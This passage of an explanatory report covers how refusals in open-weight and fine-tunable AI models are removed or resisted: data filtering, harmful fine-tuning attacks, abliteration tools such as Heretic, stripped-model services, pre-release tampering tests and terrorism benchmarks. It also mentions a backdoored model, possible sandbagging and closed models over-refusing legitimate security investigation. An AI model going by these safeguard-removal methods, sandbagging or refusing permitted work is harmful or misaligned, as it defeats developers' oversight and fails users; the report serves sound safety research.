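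| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the unfiltered model appeared more tamper-resistant than the filtered model as released, even though it had been trained on all the sensitive text. Rosati and colleagues conclude at one point that the resistance in Deep Ignorance is "simply" an artefact of how its researchers expressed the weights.

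This goes further than their evidence. Their attack was a small fraction of the length of the original one, and they used the full set of exam questions, including ones O'Brien and colleagues had removed because models can guess them. On unseen questions, the filtered model scored 45.3%, about what someone would score by always choosing the longest answer. The rescaled filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one on these questions, though that gap is uncertain with only 100 questions and three runs. Rosati and colleagues also did not report results for an unfiltered model rescaled to learn faster, which would be the fair comparison.

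Rosati and colleagues show mathematically that leaving data out of pretraining cannot guarantee that a model will be slow to recover the missing knowledge. In their simplest example, a model has one adjustable weight $a$ and outputs $ax$, and the forbidden skill is to output $x$. With $a = 0$, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the right answer, but a single training step can set $a$ to 1. A filtered language model might similarly have learned enough ordinary biology to pick up the missing knowledge quickly. Rosati and colleagues say this limits what filtering can guarantee, but that filtering can still be useful.

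Rescaling a filtered model's weights does not add knowledge, so the findings about what the model knows on release still hold, and an attacker still needs material to teach it what was left out. The number of fine-tuning steps to recovery is harder to defend as a measure of tamper resistance. A fair test would let the attacker rescale the weights and would report the fastest recovery.

### What an attack costs

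O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 GPUs, but do not make clear whether this covers one attack or all four. The table gives the cost for both cases, assuming an H200 rents for $5 an hour and each attack ran for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens.

| | If 17 hours covers all four attacks | If each attack took 17 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours for one attack | 17 × 2 ÷ 4 = 8.5 | 17 × 2 = 34 |
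| Cost of one attack | $42.50 | $170 |
| Cost per 1,000 steps | $4.25 | $17 |
| Time per 1,000 steps on two GPUs | about 26 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.14 | $0.56 |

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one attack costs about $50, allowing for the extra work of changing all the weights. They treat 10,000 fine-tuning steps as the most an attacker would need to recover the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present that number as an amount their models withstood. The $50 is therefore close to the full price of undoing the filter if Maiwald and colleagues are right, but only a minimum if O'Brien and colleagues are.

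Casper and colleagues remark that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. At these rates, 3,000 steps would cost about $13 to $51, which is consistent with their cost estimate. They would take from over an hour to about five hours on two GPUs, so finishing in minutes would require many more GPUs. Some of an attacker's attempts would also fail. Trying 40 combinations of settings, as TamperBench does, would cost about $1,700 to $6,800 with full-length runs.

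At the same rates, DETER's advantage is small in dollar terms. Its 2.09 million tokens would cost about $1.20 even at the higher price for a 6.9-billion-weight model, compared with about 6 cents for filtering alone.

Larger models cost more to attack. If each token took 100 times as much computing, the Deep Ignorance attack would cost between $4,250 and $17,000, assuming it needed the same number of tokens. This would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded attacker. Whether larger models also need more tokens is less certain. Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein-sequence models, then restored the lost ability by fine-tuning. The cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even at 3 billion weights.

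By comparison, filtering the data for Deep Ignorance took about 2,880 GPU-hours, or roughly $11,500 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for the slightly older H100. The developer pays this only once, and it is small compared with the cost of pretraining. But if computing power were the only obstacle, an attacker could undo the protection for far less than it cost to build.

### Is obtaining the data the real obstacle?

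O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, so they expect the training data to be the main bottleneck. The WMDP datasets and exams cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good fine-tuning dataset could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Data on genuinely dangerous procedures might be even harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, however, say it is unclear how much the need for data would hinder attackers.

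The argument for leaving out dangerous knowledge is strongest when the knowledge is scattered, secret or seldom written down, and weak when it is already public. Maiwald and colleagues excluded the cost of finding data from their estimate because most of the relevant protein sequences are in the public domain. They suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data. Their results give some support for this, since their models mostly became good at predicting a viral family's proteins only after training on proteins from that family.

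The high cost of a retraining dataset also protects a model only until one group pays it and publishes the data or the retrained model. The documents a filter removes are close to the dataset an attacker would want, and as a precaution O'Brien and colleagues withheld the ones they had removed.

Someone who has the documents can also skip the fine-tuning and put them in the prompt, which is partly why Tse and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other safeguards. Filtering then protects only to the extent that a model trained on a field's papers performs better than one that is merely given them in the prompt. Human experts search their own literature better than novices do, so a model without that training may also make poorer use of what it finds. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

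## What developers check before they release or rent out a model (2023–2026)

No safeguard in a model's weights is known to hold against an attacker with suitable data and enough computing power. But a developer can test what a modified version of its model would do before anyone else modifies it. A company that sells fine-tuning can repeat the test on every customer's model, while one that publishes weights has to finish testing before the release.

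### Fine-tuning services

Because a closed model stays on the provider's servers, the provider can screen a customer's fine-tuning examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, filter its answers, log its use, and verify or ban customers.

Microsoft described two checks in its 2025 guidance for Azure, its cloud service. Before training, software scans the customer's data for harmful content in categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails, and Microsoft lists the categories for the customer and doesn't charge for the job. After training, Microsoft tests the model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it.

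Testing the trained model matters because harmless data can also weaken refusals, and a scan for harmful content would not flag that data. Casper and colleagues also list reliable detection of disguised harmful data as an open technical problem. But testing can miss harmful behavior too, as Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 with a model that misbehaved only when given a secret phrase.

OpenAI tests fine-tuned models too. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer describes training GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into plans for analysing it. The model failed OpenAI's safety tests. The customer then repeated an earlier training run that had passed, using the same dataset and settings, and that model failed as well. A reply said that OpenAI had made an update to prevent this. The second failure suggests that something had changed on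 OpenAI's side, though this is one customer's account.

False alarms like this one limit how strict a provider can be. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious, and a check catches 90% of those but wrongly rejects 2% of honest jobs. It stops nine malicious jobs and about 200 honest ones, so roughly 96% of the jobs it rejects are honest. A provider that wants to keep its honest customers will be tempted to loosen the check.

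A minimum dataset size would not help much. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide sets a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

*Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, February 2025) reported how well the providers' controls were working. The team attacked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune, and an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every harmful request, and the highest harmfulness score on the StrongREJECT test was Gemini's 6%. Afterwards all four scored above 80% and seldom refused.

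Murphy and colleagues rejected one version of the DeepSeek model, even though it scored over 93% and refused only 1.7% of requests, because the attack had wiped out its reasoning and made its answers much worse. They chose another version and read its answers themselves to check that they were detailed. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, models answered even the test request they refused most often seven times.

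Google's service did not block harmful data before training, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some moderation. Murphy and colleagues write that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models, and that the companies "barely seem to be even trying". The researchers add that no known method would guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker.

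*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), the full paper on this work, concludes that deploying any fine-tunable model amounts to deploying its "evil twin", an equally capable model without safeguards. This fairly describes what the model can be made to do, but it overlooks the measures a provider can still take, including the answer filter that the paper recommends.

Providers also limit the damage by choosing which models customers may fine-tune. Claude 3 Haiku, which customers could fine-tune, was the smallest model in its family, and by February 2025 Anthropic was selling far more capable ones.

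OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, in a notice it dates to 7 May 2026. According to an email that one customer quotes in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. The quoted passages give no reason, and the customer guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money, so the closure is not evidence of a change in safety policy. It will still remove one way of retraining OpenAI's closed models.

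A developer could also use a fine-tuning service to help decide whether to publish a model's weights, by letting outsiders fine-tune the hosted model for some months and watching what they do with it. Casper and colleagues point out that such a developer would usually not want to restrict the training data, because the aim is to observe realistic misuse while the developer can still withdraw the model.

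### Testing a model without its refusals

A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge depends on how often it refuses as well as on what it knows. Suppose it refuses a share $r$ of the questions, and would answer a share $a$ of all of them correctly if it never refused. If it refuses without regard to whether it knows the answer, its score is

$$S = (1 - r)\,a$$

In an invented example, one model refuses 99% of the questions on a test but would get 60% right if it answered them all, so it scores 0.6%. Another model never refuses and scores 5%. Tested as released, the second model looks about eight times as dangerous, but the first would score 12 times as high as the second if someone removed its refusals.

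Developers of closed models therefore measure dangerous ability on versions that do not refuse. OpenAI calls these versions "helpful-only" and makes them by training a model further until it complies with unsafe requests. It made a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, which it launched in July 2025. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate a rough upper limit on what someone could extract from the public version by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

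OpenAI's tests of versions without refusals help it judge the risk from customers only because refusals can fail. With a closed model, the company can use the results to decide how much protection to add. It treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level of danger in biology and kept the system on its own servers. The developer of an open model cannot add lasting protection, so a test without refusals comes much closer to measuring what users will have.

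Murphy and colleagues want the same rule for every model that people can fine-tune, whether open or closed. Developers would test each model before and after safety training, attack it in several ways, and assess its risk on the assumption that it will help with any request as well as it can.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI says it has long believed that tests for an open release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues followed this principle when they fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to make it harmful in biology and computer security before its release in August 2025.

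They used the training methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. In biology, they focused on letting the model search the web and on training it to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it was furthest behind human experts.

The table compares the resulting biology model with scientists who hold relevant doctorates and have laboratory experience.

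| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

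For the last test, which was new, scientists wrote down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online, introduced an error into each, and described the failed result. After review, 52 procedures remained, and 12 experts answered one question on each. Because a model cannot have read the answers online, this test is better evidence about practical help than the test on published procedures.

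Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on every test except the multiple-choice one, where it led by one point. In the model card, which reports on a slightly later version, o3 leads on that test too. On a separate virology troubleshooting test, every model scored above the average human baseline of 40%, so these models were not harmless in absolute terms. To reach OpenAI's High level, a model must give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, and none of the tests measures that directly.

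In computer security, harmful fine-tuning achieved very little. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on harder challenges written for professionals. They counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. With a probability $p$ of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

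$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would therefore solve a challenge within 12 attempts 46% of the time. Even by this generous measure, the fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. No model broke through any of five simulated networks unaided.

The original gpt-oss never refused the security tasks, so removing its refusals could not improve its performance on them. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses in long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, struggling with its tools or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching a copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

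OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese companies, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether it would make open models in general more dangerous. On most biology tests, at least one of the three came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The exception was the test on unpublished procedures, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even without harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues say that the tests contributed to the decision to release.

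### Outside review and objections

Three outside reviewers examined the method: METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked highly urgent. The test on unpublished procedures was one result of the review.

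OpenAI gave reasons for refusing the other three urgent recommendations:

- The reviewers wanted the model to make several tries at each step and pick the best one, on all the tests. OpenAI had done this on some of them and expected little from doing it on the rest.
- They wanted to drop the test on published procedures as a criterion, because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because dropping it would have left a large gap.
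- They wanted a measure of how far an open model could fill in for a closed one that refuses. OpenAI replied that its closed models seldom refuse the harmless stand-in questions that make up most of the tests, so the measure would reveal little.

The review changed the tests, but the reviewers did not fine-tune the model themselves, so they did not independently replicate the attack. SecureBio did run its own tests on the fine-tuned version. On four of them, that version scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

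The results that Wallace and colleagues present as a worst case are better understood as a minimum estimate of what a modified gpt-oss could do. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and left out some skills, that their tools were basic, and that putting back the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out might have raised the scores further. OpenAI tested the model once, with the methods of 2025, but methods will improve and people will be able to modify the model for as long as copies exist. Casper and colleagues note that modest extra training and longer reasoning have already pushed some models well past their advertised ability.

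The reviewers also asked for clearer assumptions about attackers with little money. OpenAI added some explanation but left cost estimates for later. The test therefore shows what a rich and skilled attacker might get, but not how much of it a hobbyist could get for a few hundred dollars. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing the refusals and to the web browser. Removing refusals is the cheap part, which suggests that a poor attacker could get a good share of the result.

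Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the three rival open models for harm, so the rivals' worst-case ability is probably higher than their published scores indicate. The comparison therefore makes gpt-oss look like a bigger addition to the danger than it was. But the rival models were also part of OpenAI's reason for releasing gpt-oss. When the work began, the main comparison was DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared partway through, and OpenAI then judged that gpt-oss no longer advanced the frontier of open models by much.

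NTIA's definition of marginal risk has the same weakness, and the effect can add up over many releases. If ten developers in turn each publish a model three points better than the best one available, the best open model gains 30 points, though no single release made a large difference. Wallace and colleagues recognize this and recommend that developers weigh a model's absolute danger as well as what it adds. Their comparison with o3 partly does this, since OpenAI had judged o3 against a fixed threshold.

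The test also covered only the catastrophic uses that OpenAI's framework tracks. It left out self-improvement because OpenAI considered the model too far from the threshold for fine-tuning to matter. It also did not measure help with ordinary crimes such as fraud and harassment, which mostly require a model that doesn't refuse.

These objections don't make the release look reckless. The fine-tuned model performed worse than human experts on laboratory procedures, which is good evidence that gpt-oss would not have enabled a novice to build a weapon in August 2025. The objections matter more for how others use the method, because a later model could pass the same comparison by being no more dangerous than competing models.

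### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues surveyed what developers had published about the safety of their open models. Among organisations that had released a general language model in 2025, they picked the ten with the most downloads as of 15 October and took each one's most popular model from that year. They added six image and video generators, most of which earlier studies had linked to deepfakes. They read the models' technical reports and model cards for any mention of five kinds of safeguard.

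| Safeguard mentioned in the documentation | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or selecting training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of a tampered model | 1 (gpt-oss) | 0 |
| Release in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful uses before release. The nine language models without such a report include DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma 3, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5.

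Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. They also did not assess how good each safeguard was, so a company that wrote one sentence about data selection counts the same in the table above as one that wrote a whole section. For some of the six language models in the first row, the developers describe choosing data for training after pretraining, which does less to keep knowledge out of a model than filtering the pretraining data.

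Cost cannot explain why some developers don't report testing their models with the refusals removed. To train a model to be as dangerous as possible, OpenAI needed specialist data and a budget that a smaller developer may not have. Removing the refusals and repeating the ordinary tests is much cheaper, as *Badllama 3* showed in 2024. Any company that can afford to pretrain a model can afford this check, which would at least show whether the model scored low on a test of dangerous capabilities because it lacked the knowledge or because it refused to answer.

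The lack of a standard attack gives developers a reason not to publish tests of their own models. A developer that publishes the result of a thorough attack may look worse than a rival that runs a weak one or none at all. Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests, companies can get credit for superficial safeguards.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, at first only on hosted services, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. This gave Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government bodies that test advanced models, time to examine it before the weights were due. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July.

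They gave K3 two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for Z.AI's GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this field. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Because K3 had only 41 tries, its true success rate at this could still be as high as about 7%.

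The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 computers, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms.

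UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in either test. To measure full ability, the testers switched off the safeguards that companies had put around the closed American models, but they ran K3 as hosted. The comparison is probably fair because K3 tried the tasks anyway, although any help it quietly held back would make it look weaker than it is. The comparison is also incomplete, because the hosting arrangements allowed only some of the usual tests, and K3's overall rating rests on ExploitBench alone.

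The institutes reported no test of a fine-tuned K3. This may not have mattered much for computer security, because removing refusals adds little to a model that already attempts attacks, and extra training in the field also added little in the gpt-oss experiment. But gpt-oss was a much smaller model from a year earlier, and the reasons for its failures, such as giving up early, may not apply to K3.

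The institutes' assessment did not cover biology, where refusals can hide a model's ability, as they did with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning had already removed the refusals from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, so there was little reason to expect any refusals in K3 to last.

According to the trade news site Forkast, Moonshot published the model's 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. Forkast describes the safeguards on the hosted service as the only barrier to unrestricted use until then. The institutes had just found that these safeguards did not stop the model from attempting computer attacks. Their updated assessment is dated 12 August, too late to affect the decision to release K3.

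## Stripped models become easy to get (2026)

In 2023, someone who wanted an open-weight model without refusals usually had to fine-tune one or use a hobbyist's "uncensored" release. By 2026 they could choose from thousands on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, or pay a company to run one. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News. By then, abliterated models outnumbered models stripped in other ways.

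### What the counts measure

NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security and based at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, put the number of abliterated models at more than 5,000 in September, up from none in 2023. That is lower than NPR's figure from four months earlier, so the centre was probably using an older tally or a narrower definition. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 pages on Hugging Face in late September that advertised a model as uncensored or without safeguards. This total covers every method of removal and relies on publishers' claims about their models.

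All these totals probably overstate the number of distinct models, because people republish the same model in different file formats. But republishing can't explain the tenfold growth that NPR reported unless it also became far more common.

Download figures are harder to interpret. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that automates abliteration. He told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 models since its release the year before, and that these had 13 million downloads in total (The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). Both figures are his own. That is about 3,700 downloads per model, whereas gpt-oss-120b alone has over 3 million a month.

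Download counts can also overstate use, because one person may fetch the same file several times and many people try a model once and delete it. They can understate it too, since a single downloaded copy can serve thousands of people if its owner puts it online. The counts are good evidence of demand, but they don't show whether a downloader is a security tester or a fraudster.

### How fast the refusals come off

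The Financial Times used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The modified model answered questions about a poison that the original had refused to discuss. The newspaper and Alice, a company that sells AI security services, also tested a stripped version of Google's Gemma 3. It answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code to steal card details and produced stories of child sexual abuse. The newspaper gave no refusal rates, so the tests don't show how completely the refusals were removed.

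Weidmann said he had stripped Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Tech Against Terrorism found supposedly abliterated copies of one Alibaba model online within a day. Google told the Financial Times that abliteration was a known problem for all open models and that its models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Google did not mention testing a stripped copy, and Casper and colleagues had found no report of such a test for Gemma 3.

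The inventor of a recent removal method had claimed that older methods increasingly fail on new models. In November, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested that claim on five pairs of models, each an earlier and a later release from the same family. Young applied four automated editing methods to each model, and a fifth to the smallest pair, with the same limits on search effort and on how far the edit could change the model's ordinary answers. An automatic judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

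The table shows these refusal rates for the older and the newer model. The last column gives the range of differences across methods, where a positive number means the newer model kept more of its refusals.

| Older → newer model | Refused before editing | Refused after the most effective edit | Newer minus older, by method (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 3.9% → 14.0% | −4.7 to +34.4 |
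| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 26.6% → 0.6% | −26.0 to +16.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 3.6% → 10.8% | −2.5 to +61.4 |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 3.7% → 4.0% | −4.3 to +3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 4.7% → 18.0% | +4.2 to +34.1 |

The newer Qwen and OLMo models mostly kept more refusals than the older ones, the Gemma results were mixed, and the two Mistral models were about equal. The clearest gain was in OLMo, where three of the four methods left the newer model refusing 14 to 61 points more often, though an attacker could still use the fourth.

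After the most effective edit, no newer model refused more than 18% of the requests. Copies that other people had already published refused even fewer. A public version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4%, and one of Olmo 3.1 refused 0.7%, while average scores on tests of general ability moved by less than a point. Young deliberately limited his search, so the resistance he measured may disappear when someone tries harder.

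The comparison has other weaknesses. Young edited each of the larger models only once per method. When he repeated the runs on the small pair, the results typically varied by about nine points, roughly the gap between the older and newer Qwen and OLMo models under the best edit. No human checked the judge's labels. Young also compiled 200 of the requests himself, and when he left them out, the older type of method's average result for Gemma changed direction.

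### Demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE brought several stripped models to a closed briefing for members of the US House of Representatives. NCITE gave reporters an example in which its researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Members could also type their own requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the homeland security committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds, according to *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), a Politico report reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security.

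NCITE returned on 1 September for an all-day exhibition, with seven laptop stations and a larger audience of members and staff. One visitor obtained a plan for a terrorist attack, then asked the chatbot whether to go through with it, and it answered yes. Sam Hunter, who helps lead the project, told NPR that this kind of encouragement worries him more than the information does, especially when the user has no other social contact. Don Bacon, the congressman for the centre's district, had not heard of abliterated models before the event.

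The demonstrations showed that these models exist, are easy to get and will answer almost anything, but they could not show that the answers were right. Gabe Evans, another member, said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. A fluent answer to that question may be useless, and nobody in the room could test it. The published accounts also did not compare the answers with what a search engine would have found in the same time.

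### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism (2026) tried to make that comparison with a benchmark, launched at the United Nations on 1 July 2026, that tests whether models will help with terrorism. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse the group had listed. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and the group worded it in three ways: with an openly harmful purpose, with no stated purpose, and as a researcher's question. To judge how much an answer added, the group also ran the equivalent web searches and graded the difference.

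About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what the searches produced. The models refused 57% of requests outright. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger but supplied the material anyway. A search for refusal phrases would probably miscount these cases. Models complied with 17% of requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. The two stripped models in the pilot complied with 89% and 100%. The sample is small, but the result agrees with laboratory work since 2023.

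The second edition, in October, was much larger. It put 627 questions to 162 models and ranked 134 of them, as LBC's *'Nazi coach on call'* reports. Three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. As released, open and closed models scored about the same, but every abliterated model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 before abliteration and about 3 after it.

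Falcon3-7B, from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, scored 99, one of the best results for an open model. But a stripped copy gave 12 suggestions for setting up a fake charity to fund terrorists.

The group says its benchmark records whether a model provides what the user asked for, "not whether a person could act on it", so it measures compliance more than danger. The two may differ widely for the small models that people can abliterate on a laptop.

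### A company that sells access

Small models were the easiest to strip and run at home, while the largest ones still needed expensive hardware. In August 2026 Abliteration.ai, a company in Palo Alto, California, released a stripped version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from Z.AI. Customers could use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it. They needed no hardware of their own, so the computing costs that Tse and colleagues expected to limit misuse of the largest models did not stop them. A report by the news site TechCrunch in early September brought the service wider attention.

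Abliteration.ai says its model does security testing that other models refuse. One of its founders told TechCrunch that the aim was to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits, and says it is working on preventing violence, but it had not introduced robust identity checks. In TechCrunch's tests, the service agreed to write code to steal saved passwords and to help cultivate a dangerous pathogen. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety specialist, compared abliterated models to sociopaths and expected people to use them for harm.

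*Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company added a cheaper model, based on one from DeepSeek, on 23 October. Days earlier, researchers had disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about seven in ten websites. The company advertised the new model to "defenders" and said it keeps no record of what customers type or receive. A host that keeps no such records loses much of its ability to watch for abuse.

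Anthropic had itself already stripped GLM-5.3, using abliteration and other techniques, and reported in September that the modified model failed all of its refusal tests. The company thought governments and others would likely use such models to cause real harm. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but its finding about refusals matches what others have found.

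### The case for models that don't refuse

Security work is the best argument for stripped models, because a defender who wants to know whether an attack works often has to carry it out. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents, advanced closed models misclassified the investigators' requests as an attempted attack and refused them, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead. Yacine Jernite, who heads its work on machine learning and society, gave CBS News this example in arguing that "abliterated" should not be equated with "harmful". CBS News does not report that the Chinese models were stripped, so the case supports open weights more directly than removing refusals.

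Stripping may also add less skill than its sellers imply. Young cites an experiment in which removing a refusal direction raised a model's score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, while its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 0.10 to 0.47. Some security firms told TechCrunch that they valued uncensored models for advanced testing, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models, a method that aims at the specific skill a firm wants.

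Hunter suggests that police could also use these models to simulate possible attacks, and Noam Schwartz, who runs Alice, mentions security research and catching criminals. Many ordinary users complain that mainstream models mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. Weidmann objects on political grounds. He told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. His argument about who sets the limits is serious, but it would be stronger if abliteration let users choose their own. In practice, abliteration tends to remove refusals on weapons and child abuse along with the irritating ones.

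### Has anyone traced harm to them?

There is little public evidence of harm. The House committee's release says that extremists are increasingly turning to uncensored models but gives no figures or cases. NPR found several X accounts whose owners claimed to have made pornography with abliterated models. In a chat room that supported the Islamic State, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Heretic to a user who wanted help with scam calls. None of these examples establishes that a crime followed or that a stripped model made it easier.

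In the firmest case of extremist use, Tech Against Terrorism found that a self-described National Socialist had given a stripped model a persona and sold access to the chatbot for $14.88, a price that refers to neo-Nazi slogans. The chatbot answered questions about explosives and biological toxins. According to CBS News, the October report found no other evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. That finding presumably covers only stripped models, because Tech Against Terrorism separately lists more than 30 public cases in which AI played a part in terrorism or violent extremism.

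Some of the best-known allegations involve ordinary chatbots with their safeguards in place. Florida's attorney general, for example, is investigating OpenAI because the suspect in a shooting at Florida State University allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. So determined people may not need stripped models, since they can get past the refusals of ordinary ones or ask questions that no model would refuse.

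It could also reflect which conversations investigators can find. OpenAI can search its records for a suspect's account, but when a model runs on someone's own laptop, the prompts may exist only there. Police would have to seize the laptop, find the model and recover the conversation before they could connect it to a crime.

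## Who is responsible for tamper resistance (2025–December 2026)

A model that helps someone commit a crime may have been trained by one company, stripped of its refusals by someone else, distributed by a website and run for the user by another company. In 2024 Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies and civil society groups, published a voluntary guide that divided the safety work among the model providers who train the original, the adapters who fine-tune it, the services that host it and the developers who build products on it.

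This division works when everyone in the chain wants the product to be safe, but someone who modifies a model to remove its refusals has no reason to follow the guide. Casper and colleagues add that open models are often modified and redistributed many times across several countries, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for harm. For example, a Chinese company might train a model, a hobbyist in Germany remove its refusals, an American website distribute the modified version and a Californian company sell access to a user in Brazil.

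The table adds public institutes and funders to the guide's list and combines product developers with the companies that run models for others.

| Party | What it could do | What the law requires | What it does |
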